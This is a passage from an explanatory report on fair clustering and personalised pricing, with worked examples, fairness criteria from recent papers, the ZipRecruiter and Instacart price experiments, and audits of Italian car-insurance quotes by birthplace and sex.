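$\delta_i$ is the radius of the smallest circle around customer $i$ that contains at least $n/k$ customers. The original version requires each centre to be a customer, but an analyst can apply the same test when the centres are averages. For nine customers and two clusters, $n/k$ is 4.5, so the circle must contain five people, including customer $i$. The circle around the customer at 38 minutes has a radius of 28.

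All nine customers pass this test in the third grouping, including the two at 38 and 42 minutes who pay different prices. The test stops an algorithm from placing every centre far from a dense neighbourhood, but it does not require neighbours to share a cluster. It also gives little protection to someone with unusual habits, because their nearest neighbours are far away and the permitted distance to a centre is therefore long.

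Anderson and colleagues tried to protect neighbours directly. Their algorithm gives each person a probability of joining each cluster and limits how far those probabilities can differ between similar people. One version of the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\lvert p_{ik}-p_{jk}\rvert \le F(i,j)$$

where $p_{ik}$ is person $i$'s chance of joining cluster $k$, and $F(i,j)$ is small when $i$ and $j$ are alike. If the customers at 38 and 42 minutes each have a 50% chance of joining either cluster and the computer draws separately for each, their chances are identical. They will still pay different prices half the time. The paper acknowledges that a single draw can be unfair and has repeated decisions in mind, such as a series of product recommendations. Someone who gets one insurance quote a year would wait a long time for the luck to even out.

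A more recent criterion concerns the boundary itself. Karra, Papanikou and colleagues (2026), in *UniFair*, argue that one social group may sit closer to the cluster boundaries than another, so that small errors or changes in the data move its members more often. In k-means, the distance from customer $i$ to the nearest boundary is

$$b_i=\frac{d_{i2}^2-d_{i1}^2}{2\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert}$$

where $d_{i1}$ and $d_{i2}$ are the customer's distances to the nearest average, $\mu_1$, and the second nearest, $\mu_2$. For the customer at 38 minutes in the first grouping, those distances are 20 and 28, the averages are 48 apart, and the boundary is 4 minutes away. The algorithm squares these distances, averages them within each social group and tries to raise the lowest average.

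Among the nine customers, the Hispanic average is lower, at 651 compared with 813.6 for the others. Yet the two people most likely to change cluster, at 38 and 42 minutes, both belong to the other group. The customers at 70 and 80 minutes are so far from the boundary that they raise that group's average. Karra and colleagues chose an average so that isolated points near a boundary would not dominate the result. That seems the wrong choice for pricing, because those points represent the customers whose prices are least stable.

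### What recent algorithms achieve

Fairness conditions usually make clusters less compact. How much less depends on the data and the algorithm. Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026), in *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, build the balance condition into the k-means step that assigns people to clusters. One of their tests used 40,004 records from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaign, with married and single customers as the social groups. The table shows their strictest setting, which required every cluster to have nearly the same mix of the two groups as the whole dataset. "Cost" in the table means the total squared distance.

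| Clusters | Balance under ordinary k-means | Ordinary cost | Cost with balance, best 2026 method | Cost with balance, 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 2,396 | 2,397 (+0.04%) | 2,426 (+1%) |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1,326 | 1,389 (+5%) | 1,831 (+38%) |
| 10 | 0.09 | 824 | 951 (+15%) | 1,525 (+85%) |
| 15 | 0.07 | 678 | 810 (+19%) | 1,488 (+119%) |

With two clusters, ordinary k-means was already almost balanced, so the balance condition barely increased the spread within clusters. With fifteen, it increased the spread by 19%, or by 9% when the researchers let the balance fall 30% below the target. The older method, which they adapted for the comparison, more than doubled the spread, so weak algorithms may explain much of the apparent loss of compactness in earlier work on fair clustering. These figures don't show how the condition would affect the bank's profits or its customers' offers.

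The same paper includes two artificial datasets of 21 points, seven in each of three colours. When all the points came from the same distribution, balancing the colours across three clusters raised the clustering objective (lower is better) by about 1%, from 1.157 to 1.173. When each colour had its own distribution, the objective more than tripled, from 0.868 to 2.859. So balancing tends to worsen the clustering most when social groups differ, which is also when ordinary clustering is most likely to separate them.

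Karra and colleagues tested the boundary method on four standard datasets with five or seven clusters and ten random starts, using sex or marital status as the protected trait. The worst-placed social group ended up further from the cluster boundaries, while the clusters became only slightly less compact. Improving this kind of fairness sometimes made another kind a little worse, because the highest average distance to a cluster centre could rise as boundary distances grew.

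Maity and colleagues combined the nearest-neighbour criterion with a search for outliers. On a census dataset called Adult, with ten clusters, the worst-served person not discarded as an outlier was 1.2 times as far from a centre as the criterion allows, compared with 1.4 times for a 2024 algorithm. The total squared distance also fell from 61,400 to 45,000, partly because the method leaves hundreds of the roughly 40,000 records out of the total. The discarded people have no fairness guarantee, although a company would still have to give them a price.

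*Fair Clustering with Clusterlets*, by Setzu and Guidotti (2025), presents a method that clusters each social group separately and then joins the pieces into mixed clusters. Some versions can put the same person in more than one cluster. That may be harmless in research, but a company using the method to set prices would have to decide which cluster's price that person should pay.

#### Combinations of traits

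A clustering can look fair for sex and for ethnicity separately while concentrating, say, Hispanic women in one cluster. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, consider every combination of traits. Balance works badly here. If a subgroup has fewer members than there are clusters, at least one cluster must contain none of them, and the balance is zero whatever the algorithm does. They use this measure instead:

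$$\Delta=\max_s\ \pi_s\sum_k\lvert p_k-p_{k|s}\rvert$$

$\pi_s$ is subgroup $s$'s share of all customers, $p_k$ is the share of all customers in cluster $k$, and $p_{k|s}$ is the share of the subgroup in that cluster. On a dataset of bank customers, the method reduced this gap to 0.0000 (rounded to four decimal places), compared with 0.0354 for the best result from an earlier method. The average squared distance was 0.27, against 0.24 for the earlier method. On a dataset with 18 traits and 1,180 subgroups, the gap fell from 0.0171 to 0.0056, but the average squared distance rose from 0.58 to 0.86.

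Multiplying by $\pi_s$ keeps a tiny subgroup from dominating the measure, but it also means that the subgroup hardly affects it. Suppose a company has two equally large clusters, and one subgroup makes up 1% of its customers. If every member of that subgroup is in the more expensive cluster, the subgroup scores 0.01. A subgroup that makes up half the customers would get the same score if 51% of its members were in that cluster, though few people would consider the two situations equally unfair.

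### Whether balanced clusters make prices fair

Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, object that researchers rarely examine what happens to people after the clustering. They model a person's benefit as

$$u_i=f_i(d_i,L_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to the centre of the person's cluster and $L_i$ is the outcome attached to that cluster. In a shop, $L_i$ would be the price or the voucher. The balance condition doesn't mention it.

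This objection has limits, because exact balance does prevent one kind of unfairness. If every cluster has exactly the same social mix and everyone in a cluster pays the same price, each social group faces the same prices in the same proportions.

In practice, though, the condition usually allows a range of proportions. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a social group that makes up half the dataset and may make up 40% to 60% of each cluster. Suppose a company has 500 Hispanic customers and 500 others, in two clusters of 500. The first contains 300 Hispanic customers and the second 200, so both meet the condition. If the company charges £110 in the first cluster and £100 in the second, Hispanic customers pay £2 more on average than the others. If it raises the first cluster's price to £200, they pay £20 more on average, even though the make-up of the clusters hasn't changed.

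A company may also vary prices within a cluster. If it balances its clusters by ethnicity but then uses a second model to set each customer's margin, that model could reintroduce a price gap between ethnic groups. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that using two fair algorithms in sequence does not necessarily produce a fair result.

Balancing the ethnic mix of clusters could interfere with an insurer's risk estimates. Analysts sometimes fit a separate, simple model to each cluster, which works because the members are alike. Dickerson and colleagues construct a case where this gives perfect predictions with ordinary clusters and poor ones with balanced clusters, because the balanced clusters combine people who follow different patterns. If an insurer estimated claims this way, balancing could move some drivers' quotes further from their expected cost. Testing the premiums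 themselves is a more direct way to judge whether a more even ethnic mix would justify that.

Balancing can also burden one group more than the other. In another of the paper's examples, two balanced clusterings have almost the same total clustering cost, but one moves mainly red points to distant centres and the other moves mainly blue points. A researcher who reports only the total would not notice the difference.

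The paper proves that balancing social groups only in some regions can do better than balancing them everywhere or considering distance alone. In its example, people value both a nearby centre and a mixed cluster, and mixing the two social groups requires short moves in one region and long moves in another. Balancing everywhere or considering only distance gives each group an average benefit of at most $2r$, where $r$ is a unit of distance. Balancing only in the region with short moves gives each group at least $3r$. The proof assumes that people value a mixed cluster for its own sake, which is plausible when the clusters determine schools but unlikely when they determine vouchers.

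A company with exactly balanced clusters could still charge loyal customers more, as long as loyal customers were equally common in every social group. Nearly all the methods that compare social groups also require the company to know each customer's group, so a company without data on ethnicity couldn't use them to balance its clusters by ethnicity.

### Fair labelled clustering

A partial answer is to look at the offers people receive and ignore which cluster they came from. Esmaeili and Dickerson (2022), in *Fair Labeled Clustering*, give the example of a company that examines each cluster's centre and then decides whether its members will get a mediocre, good or excellent deal. These outcomes are the labels. For each label $L$ and social group $h$, their method requires

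$$l_h\sum_{j:\,\ell(j)=L}\lvert C_j\rvert\ \le\ \sum_{j:\,\ell(j)=L}\lvert C_j^h\rvert\ \le\ u_h\sum_{j:\,\ell(j)=L}\lvert C_j\rvert$$

The sums cover all clusters with that label. $C_j^h$ contains the members of cluster $j$ who belong to social group $h$, and $l_h$ and $u_h$ are the lowest and highest shares allowed.

Suppose a company has four clusters of 100 customers. Two are priced at £100 and are 80% and 20% Hispanic. The other two are priced at £110 and are 70% and 30% Hispanic. Half the customers at each price are Hispanic, so the labelled method moves no one. Making every cluster half Hispanic would mean moving 100 of the 400 people without changing the ethnic mix at either price.

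Esmaeili and Dickerson tested the idea on 32,561 people in the Adult dataset, with five racial categories. They gave the positive label to clusters with an average capital gain of at least 1,100, treating them as the audience for an expensive product. Each racial category's share of each label had to stay within 10% of its share of the whole dataset. This increased clustering error, a measure of how poorly the clusters fit the data, by as little as 0.59%, while balancing every cluster increased it by up to 70%. On 30,000 credit card records, balancing the labels again increased the error less than balancing every cluster, though the difference was smaller. This is expected, because balancing the labels is an easier condition to meet.

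If a company can attach any label to any cluster, it can leave every customer in the nearest cluster and draw lots to decide which clusters get the better deal. On average, the same proportion of each social group would then get the better deal. However, a single draw could still favour clusters where most members belong to the same social group.

The labelled method suits a company with a few standard vouchers much better than an insurer that calculates a different quote for almost everyone. It also treats everyone with the same label as equally well off. The £2 gap in the earlier example could still arise if the limits were loose, and customers at 38 and 42 minutes could still be on opposite sides of a cut-off.

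None of these studies, from 2019 to 2026, measured its method's effect on real offers or insurance quotes. The capital-gain threshold in the Adult experiment was somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers admit. The Portuguese bank data came from a real marketing campaign, but the researchers measured only the clusters. Dickerson and colleagues complain that researchers in the field often don't report which features they left out or how they scaled the rest, although either choice can change who is grouped together. They single out one detailed real-world application for praise, a study of access to polling places in Florida and North Carolina.

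## Models and experiments on who gains and who loses from personalised prices

Economists judge personalised prices by what each customer gains or loses, regardless of how the seller grouped customers. They usually measure this with consumer surplus, the most each buyer would have paid minus the price they did pay, added up over all buyers. Someone who would have paid up to £70 for a subscription and gets it for £48 has a surplus of £22, while someone who doesn't buy has a surplus of zero.

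### Two groups and one seller

A hypothetical streaming service has no rivals, and an extra subscriber costs it nothing. Its potential customers are 120 students and 120 other people. The most that students would pay for a year is spread evenly between £0 and £80, and the most that the others would pay is spread evenly between £0 and £120. If the service has to charge everyone the same, its most profitable price is £48. If it can tell the groups apart, it charges students £40 and everyone else £60.

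| | One price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Students' price | £48 | £40 |
| Students who subscribe | 48 | 60 |
| Students' surplus | £768 | £1,200 |
| Other customers' price | £48 | £60 |
| Other customers who subscribe | 72 | 60 |
| Other customers' surplus | £2,592 | £1,800 |
| Total consumer surplus | £3,360 | £3,000 |
| Seller's revenue | £5,760 | £6,000 |

With separate prices, students gain £432 in total and other customers lose £792. Customers as a whole therefore lose £360, which is more than the extra £240 the seller earns. The service sells 120 subscriptions either way, but separate prices shift twelve of them from other customers who value a subscription at £48 to £60 to students who value it at £40 to £48.

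The result changes if no student would pay more than £20. The most profitable single price is then £60, and no student subscribes. With separate prices, the service charges students £10 and everyone else still pays £60. Sixty students subscribe and gain a total surplus of £300. The case for separate prices is therefore strongest when nobody in a group would buy at the single price.

### When total consumer surplus rises or falls

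The economist Arthur Pigou showed in 1920 that separate prices reduce total consumer surplus when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, as it does in the first example. He compared a seller that knows nothing about its customers with one that knows exactly which group each belongs to. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) covers the cases in between, which matter more in practice because customer data is never perfect.

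Suppose the streaming service uses clustering to guess who is a student and gets a third of each group wrong. The most profitable price is £45 for the cluster of 80 students and 40 others, and £51.43 for the cluster of 40 students and 80 others. Total consumer surplus is about £3,321, so it falls by much less than with perfect information. But the 40 misclassified students face a higher price than they would if the service knew nothing about anyone.

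Farboodi and colleagues separate three effects of this kind of data. Prices spread out within each group, since some students are now charged £45 and others £51.43. One group also gets more of the cuts than the other. The cut and the rise may also differ in size, as they do here, at £3 and £3.43. The shape of each group's demand determines whether these effects help or hurt on balance. More data is certain to help, or certain to hurt, only under fairly strict conditions. One is that the groups' demand must not differ too much, which rules out the example where no student would pay more than £20.

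*Screening and Segmenting* (Bergemann, Heumann and Wang, 2024) models a monopolist that adjusts quality as well as price. In this model, any division of customers into groups harms them if demand is sufficiently more responsive than supply. Otherwise, some divisions can help them.

A regulator rarely knows what each customer would have paid. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, show how to use prices and sales before and after a change to set limits on how much customers gained or lost overall. In the streaming example, no more than 60 students benefit from the £8 cut, so they gain at most £480. Sixty other customers pay £12 more each, which costs them £720, so customers lose at least £240 overall. If the seller also chose its most profitable prices both before and after the change, the paper's formula puts the largest possible loss at £443,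 compared with a true loss of £360.

Their method assumes a single seller and demand that stays the same between the two dates. It can also show that segmentation doesn't explain a set of prices. A seller that segments its customers to make more money should not lose revenue, so a drop in revenue would suggest that the prices varied for another reason, such as an experiment.

### Competition

Competition can reverse the result. Suppose two broadband companies each spend £30 to serve a customer. Nobody will pay more than £50, and customers switch only if the other company is more than £10 cheaper. If each company must charge everyone the same price, both can charge £50. To win the other's customers, a company would have to cut its price to just under £40 for its own customers too, which would double its sales but halve its margin.

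If the companies can target their offers, each can quote the other's customers as little as £30 without changing the price its own customers pay. To keep its customers, each company must then charge them no more than £40, so every customer saves £10. CCIA, a technology industry lobby group, cites theoretical work by Armstrong and Vickers for this kind of effect.

The argument depends on customers noticing the rival's offer, so even fierce competition may do little for people who don't shop around. If a company can identify them, it can go on charging them £50, much as British car insurers overcharged loyal customers before the ban on price walking.

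### Equal prices or equal access

Total surplus says nothing about which social groups gain. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, set out several things that a fair price might mean. Two of the most important are equal average prices and equal access:

$$\mathbb{E}[P \mid A=a]=\mathbb{E}[P \mid A=b]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[D(P) \mid A=a]=\mathbb{E}[D(P) \mid A=b]$$

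$P$ is the price a customer faces, $A$ is the protected trait, and $D(P)$ is 1 if the customer buys at that price and 0 if not. The first condition compares the prices the two groups face, and the second compares the share of each group that buys.

These two aims can conflict, as the streaming example shows if students are treated as a protected group. At a single price of £48, only 40% of students subscribe, compared with 60% of the others. With separate prices, half of each group subscribes, but the others pay £20 more than students.

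A third condition is that two people whose data differ only in the protected trait should face the same price. This does not guarantee equal average prices across groups, though many people would call it equal treatment. Kallus and Zhou mention the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company whose pricing by postcode led to higher prices for Asian customers.

Suppose a company charges £110 in one area and £100 in another, and 70% of its Hispanic customers but 30% of its other customers live in the £110 area. Hispanic customers pay £107 on average and the others pay £103. If the company can't use ethnicity to set prices, it can equalise the averages only by charging the same in both areas. If it can use ethnicity, it could charge Hispanic customers £2 less and everyone else £2 more, so that both groups average £105. But Hispanic customers would then pay £4 less than their non-Hispanic neighbours.

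Kallus and Zhou show that, when demand is linear, a seller required to equalise average prices between two groups earns less if it must ignore the trait that defines them. In one special case, some customers in both groups would also pay less if the seller could use the trait. Removing ethnicity from the data is therefore not obviously fairer, although the law may require it.

Errors in the seller's model can make a group's prices too low or too high. If the model underestimates how many people in a group would buy, that mistake alone leads the seller to charge them too little. But if it also underestimates how strongly they react to price, the seller may charge them too much. Checking whether predictions are equally accurate for each group is therefore not enough to tell whether the prices are fair.

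In Kallus and Zhou's view, which condition matters depends on the product. For ordinary consumer goods, they favour equal average prices. For vaccines and similar goods, they care more about access, because lower prices for poorer households could allow more people who would benefit greatly to buy them. For insurance and loans, they favour charging people with the same relevant data the same price, with prices that match expected cost. They associate revenue-driven pricing with consumer goods rather than insurance, which is hard to reconcile with the FCA's finding that nearly all the insurers and brokers it sampled varied their margins.

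### Similar prices for similar customers

Another proposal makes no use of protected traits. Das, Dhamal and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets*, limit how far prices can differ between customers with similar features:

$$\lvert p_i-p_j\rvert\le\alpha\, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the prices for segments $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their features, and $\alpha$ is the largest price gap allowed per unit of distance.

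Suppose $\alpha$ is 12.5p per minute. If the company measures the distance between individual customers, the prices for the customers who spent 38 and 42 minutes comparing prices can differ by at most 50p. The rule is much weaker if the company measures the distance between cluster averages. In the k-means grouping that separated these two customers, the averages were 15.6 and 63 minutes, so the rule would allow a gap of £5.92. A company could therefore truthfully say that it charges similar segments similar prices while treating two nearly identical people quite differently.

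Das and colleagues measure how much the rule reduces revenue by dividing the revenue from the seller's preferred prices by its revenue under the rule. With two segments, this ratio is at most two at the best prices the rule permits. One price for everyone always satisfies the rule, and a seller that charges everyone whichever segment's ideal price earns more keeps at least half its revenue. Das and colleagues write that the ratio can be arbitrarily large, but their proof is an example with two segments, so the claim can't hold there for the best permitted prices.

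A rule that limits price gaps can cost the seller more when there are more segments. Suppose one customer would pay £1,000, ten would pay £100, a hundred would pay £10 and a thousand would pay £1. Charging each person the most they would pay brings in £4,000, while the best single price brings in £1,111. If the rule allowed only tiny gaps, the seller would earn little more than £1,111.

Das and colleagues get a much more reassuring result when each segment's revenue is a concave function of price, which means that each further price rise adds less revenue than the last and eventually reduces it. The ratio is then at most

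$$\frac{2}{1+\min\left\{\alpha\,\dfrac{d_{\min}}{\bar v-\underline v},\,1\right\}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the distance between the two closest segments and $\bar v-\underline v$ is the range of possible prices. If the rule lets the closest segments differ by half that range, the seller keeps at least 75% of its revenue.

That is a worst case, and the actual cost can be tiny. If the rule limited the gap in the streaming example to £10, the service would charge students £44 and the others £54. Its revenue would fall by 1%, from £6,000 to £5,940, and total consumer surplus would rise from £3,000 to £3,150. But students would pay £4 more, so a rule meant to protect individuals can hurt the group that gained from separate prices.

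Gallego and Berbeglia (2021), in *Bounds and Heuristics for Multi-Product Personalized Pricing*, study a seller that sorts customer types into clusters and prices each cluster separately. K-means did well in their numerical tests, but the tests measured only the seller's profit.

Customers may also compare prices with people they know. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, note that a strict limit on price gaps between connected customers leads to nearly uniform prices in most networks, because the limit also constrains prices between strangers who are linked through friends. If friends' prices can differ by at most £1, the prices for two strangers linked by four friendships can differ by at most £4. Chen and colleagues instead assume that people buy less when they pay more than their friends do on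 average, and they limit the gap in average price between protected groups. This approach lets a seller keep some price differences, but protects people only to the extent that they find out what others paid.

### The ZipRecruiter experiments

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) tested personalised prices on real buyers. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a US website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. The buyers were small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill.

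In the first experiment, in August and September 2015, ZipRecruiter randomly assigned 7,867 prospective customers to one of ten monthly prices between \$19 and \$399. At its usual price of \$99, 24% signed up, compared with 18% at \$199 and 11% at \$399. Doubling the price reduced sign-ups by only a quarter, so the company could have been charging far more.

Dubé and Misra did not cluster the customers. They used twelve facts that each firm gave when it registered, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered, and turned them into 133 yes-or-no variables. From these they estimated each firm's chance of buying at any price:

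$$\Pr(\text{buy})=\frac{e^{a(x)+b(x)p}}{1+e^{a(x)+b(x)p}}$$

$p$ is the price and $x$ is the firm's answers. $a(x)$ reflects how much the firm wants the service, and $b(x)$, normally negative, reflects how strongly it reacts to price. The model's best single price was \$327. Its personalised prices ran from \$126 to \$6,292, with a median of \$277. ZipRecruiter's managers would not charge more than \$499.

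The second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested the model on 5,315 new small firms. About a quarter saw \$99, another quarter saw \$249, and the rest saw a personalised price of up to \$499.

| Price | Share who signed up | Revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|
| \$99 | 23% | \$22.57 |
| \$249 | 15% | \$37.79 |
| Personalised | 15% | \$41.59 |

An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is close to profit. Most of the gain came from raising the price for everyone. Personalisation added another 10%, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.069). ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to \$249 soon after the first experiment and kept it there for years.

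Dubé and Misra calculated consumer surplus from their model rather than measuring it directly in the experiment. The result depends heavily on which single price they compare personalised prices with.

| Personalised prices | Compared with | Firms that pay less | Change in total consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | \$327 for everyone | 63% | −25% |
| Capped at \$499 | \$327 for everyone | 63% | −2% |
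| Capped at \$499 | \$249 for everyone | Under half | −11% |

The "under half" follows from the median of \$277, which is above \$249. No firm in the main analysis would have paid less than the original \$99. Dubé and Misra chose \$327 as their main comparison because they expected a mature company to find its most profitable price eventually. This choice is reasonable for a study of personalisation alone, but ZipRecruiter never charged everyone \$327.

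CCIA cites what appears to be this experiment as evidence that over 60% of "individual consumers" pay less under personalisation, mainly shoppers on tight budgets or with less urgent needs. The buyers in the experiment were businesses, and the saving is measured against the hypothetical \$327.

Smaller firms and those hiring part-time staff were more likely to get a price below \$327, while firms that offered generous benefits tended to pay more. Dubé and Misra therefore also tried measures that give extra weight to customers with little surplus. On the measure that favoured these customers most, uncapped personalised prices scored 39% higher than a uniform price of \$327. Whether personalisation was good for customers depends partly on how much weight one gives to those with the least surplus.

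They also examined what would happen if ZipRecruiter could use only some of its data. They divided the variables into six types and tried 62 combinations. Every combination reduced total consumer surplus compared with the \$327 price, by up to 30%. But customers sometimes did better when the company could use more data. Surplus was almost \$1 per prospective customer higher when prices could depend on the type of firm and the number of vacancies as well as job benefits than when they depended on job benefits alone. Letting the company use the job category or the state made customers worse off. A rule that bans one kind of data could therefore help or hurt customers, depending on what the company uses instead.

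### The Instacart price tests

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) presents the best-known recent evidence on groceries. The think tank investigated Instacart, a US grocery-delivery platform, with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In each of five tests in September 2025, volunteers simultaneously added the same 18 to 20 items from one shop to their baskets and took screenshots of the prices. Three of the shops were Safeways and two were Targets. The investigators chose collection from the shop where they could, so that delivery would not affect the prices.

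The investigators analysed only 193 submissions, although 437 people took part, because many of the others were incomplete or showed the wrong product or shop. They found more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, Wheat Thins crackers cost \$3.99 for 8% of shoppers and \$4.89 for 62%. Basket totals varied by about 7%.

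Groundwork Collaborative converted that 7% into a possible \$1,200 a year for a family of four. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one family always gets the most expensive basket and another always gets the cheapest. If the company reassigns prices at random for each test, most families will get higher prices on some items and lower prices on others. In one test, the shopper with the cheapest basket had the highest price for peanut butter and carrots.

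#### Random prices or personal data

The investigators looked for a link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income and, in the Target tests, past use of Instacart. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. Instacart replied that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data. It said that most customers saw the standard price and that only ten retailers were involved. According to CBS (2025), Instacart also denied that this was dynamic pricing, saying that prices never changed in real time.

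The evidence therefore fits a random price experiment much better than personalised pricing. It can't rule out small differences between social groups, because each test had only about 40 usable submissions on average and the volunteers were not representative. Instacart also said in its marketing that its software could use age, household size and income in experiments, but this doesn't prove that it did.

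Shoppers can fairly complain that random prices are unequal and that few of them knew they were in an experiment, but not that they were charged more for being poor or loyal. Prices based on personal data could put the same people at a disadvantage every week. A random test can still be the first step towards such prices, as it was at ZipRecruiter. Instacart's chief executive described a more modest aim in 2024, to learn which product categories customers were most price-sensitive about.

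Instacart said that food and household brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on promotions. The investigators also found that some shoppers paid the same for an item but saw different discounts, though they could not tell why. Everyone at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup at \$4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from \$5.29 to \$5.59.

Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs and had been testing the size of that charge. It ended all its price tests on 22 December 2025, saying the tests had left some people questioning its prices (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By then the FTC had opened an investigation, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends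 Pricing Experiments* (2025). Instacart now promises that two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time will see the same prices, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*.

### Averages and vulnerable customers

A randomised experiment is the best way for a seller to learn how customers react to a price on average, but the seller learns much less about any one customer. Suppose a shop sends a coupon to 100 customers chosen at random, and 30 of them buy. Of another 100 who got no coupon, 20 buy. If the coupon put nobody off, it persuaded about ten people, and about 20 used it for something they would have bought anyway. The shop can't tell which buyers the coupon persuaded, because it never sees the same person both with and without the coupon.

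One of Kallus and Zhou's fairness conditions compares discounts only among people who buy because of the discount. The condition is attractive because it excludes coupons that didn't change whether someone bought, but a shop can check it only by making further assumptions about how people behave.

Even a large pricing experiment may include too few people from a small group to show how prices affect them. ZipRecruiter's first test had about 787 firms at each price. If a consumer business ran a test of that size and 2% of its customers had a serious illness, about 16 such customers would see each price. At ZipRecruiter's rates of sale, four of the 16 would buy at \$99 and three at \$199, a difference too small to learn much from. Sellers also usually have no record of which customers are ill, recently bereaved or unable to read the website easily.

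The data may also misrepresent the people it does cover. A customer who keeps buying after a price rise may be well off, or may be housebound and have no other shop that delivers. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so a pricing model recommends the same increase. Consumer surplus has a related weakness, because it counts a pound lost by a poor customer the same as a pound lost by a rich one. Kallus and Zhou add that poor households may pay little for preventive healthcare because they have little money, even when they would benefit greatly from it.

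These experiments leave out some customers. ZipRecruiter's tests included only firms that had completed its registration pages. Testers in the Instacart investigation had to follow a video call, use the app and upload screenshots at the same time, so the investigation included few of the people who find online shopping hardest.

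## Car-insurance quotes by neighbourhood, birthplace and income

Researchers outside an insurer can't experiment with its prices, as ZipRecruiter did with its own, but they can audit its quotes. They invent a driver, request a quote, then change one detail, such as the postcode, and request another. If the price changes by more than it does when they submit identical details twice, that detail affects the quote.

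An audit needs no help from the insurer, and it is good evidence of how a pricing system treats the information it receives. It doesn't show why the price changed. If $C$, $E$ and $M$ are the expected claims, expenses and margin in a quote, the difference between two quotes before tax is

$$\Delta P=\Delta C+\Delta E+\Delta M$$

and the auditor sees only $\Delta P$. A gap of £100 between two postcodes could be £100 of extra expected claims or £100 of extra margin. It could even be £130 of extra claims, partly offset by a thinner margin. A new postcode also changes many things at once, including the traffic, the crime rate and the ethnic mix of the neighbours.

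US researchers have tried to account for risk when comparing prices, with mixed results. A 2007 study in Los Angeles collected 836 quotes that differed only by postcode. It found higher prices in areas with more poor and Black residents, even after allowing for measures of risk. The news organisation ProPublica reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by comparing premiums with payouts in Illinois and three other states. But a 1998 study of Missouri found no sign that insurers made higher profits in areas with more minority residents.

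### Birthplace and sex in Italy

*Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) summarises that American work and reports a much larger audit. In July 2020 the team collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies through a popular Italian comparison website. Their invented drivers covered every combination of two sexes, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two annual mileages and six claims histories. That makes 2,592 drivers, or 2,160 after removing 18-year-olds in a car too powerful for them to drive legally.

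Insurers change their prices over time, and websites may be running price tests. The researchers therefore requested quotes for each set of 12 drivers, who differed only in sex or birthplace, one after another in random order. They then repeated the first request in the set to see how much the price for an identical driver changed. Because of a design mistake, they did this for only 71 of the 180 sets.

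The table compares drivers born elsewhere with otherwise identical drivers born in Milan. The last column uses the average of the five cheapest quotes.

| Comparison | Median extra, cheapest quote | Median extra, five cheapest | Pairs within €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome | €10 | €7 | 5% |
| Born in Naples | €27 | €53 | 6% |
| Born in Romania | €17 | €39 | 9% |
| Born in Ghana | €57 | €84 | 5% |
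| Born in Laos | €56 | €78 | 6% |
| Women compared with men | €0 | €0 | 39% |
| Same driver, repeated | €0 | €0 | 89% |

Birthplace clearly affected the price, usually in favour of people born in Milan. Sex had no consistent effect, but it often mattered in individual cases. In 5% of pairs, the woman's five cheapest quotes were on average at least €187 more expensive than the man's, and in another 5% they were at least €173 cheaper. An audit reporting only the average gap between men and women would have missed these differences. EU law bars insurers from setting individual premiums by sex, and Italy's insurance regulator had asked companies in 2014 to stop taking country of birth into account.

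In December 2020 the researchers collected another 288 quotes directly from one company's website, for 32-year-olds with good claims records. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos were typically quoted €213 more than those born in Milan, and in the worst 5% of cases the difference was at least €1,116. The company's quotes on the comparison website had shown a similar pattern, so the comparison website probably wasn't the cause.

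Audits usually can't show whether a surcharge reflects risk, but this one offers some evidence. One insurer had previously told Italy's anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver got their licence. However, the invented drivers on the company's website had arrived in Italy two years before getting their licences. Only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, too few for any insurer to estimate their claim rate. This company's median surcharge was the same for Ghana and Laos, which suggests it grouped the two countries. If so, it charged drivers born in Laos based on the actual or presumed claims record of people born elsewhere.

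Four of the nine companies appeared to use neither sex nor birthplace, so an insurer can evidently do business without them. The medians don't show how much foreign-born drivers in Italy overpay, because the audit gave every combination equal weight, including those with the worst possible claims record, and had no drivers over 32.

#### Drivers who saw fewer quotes

Riskier drivers also had fewer companies to choose from. Eighteen-year-olds received 7.1 quotes on average and 32-year-olds received 9.8, while repeating an identical request changed the number by only 0.17 on average. One company never quoted for 18-year-olds. Another never quoted for drivers in the worst claims class, and a third quoted for every driver in Rome and Milan but only 26% of those in Naples.

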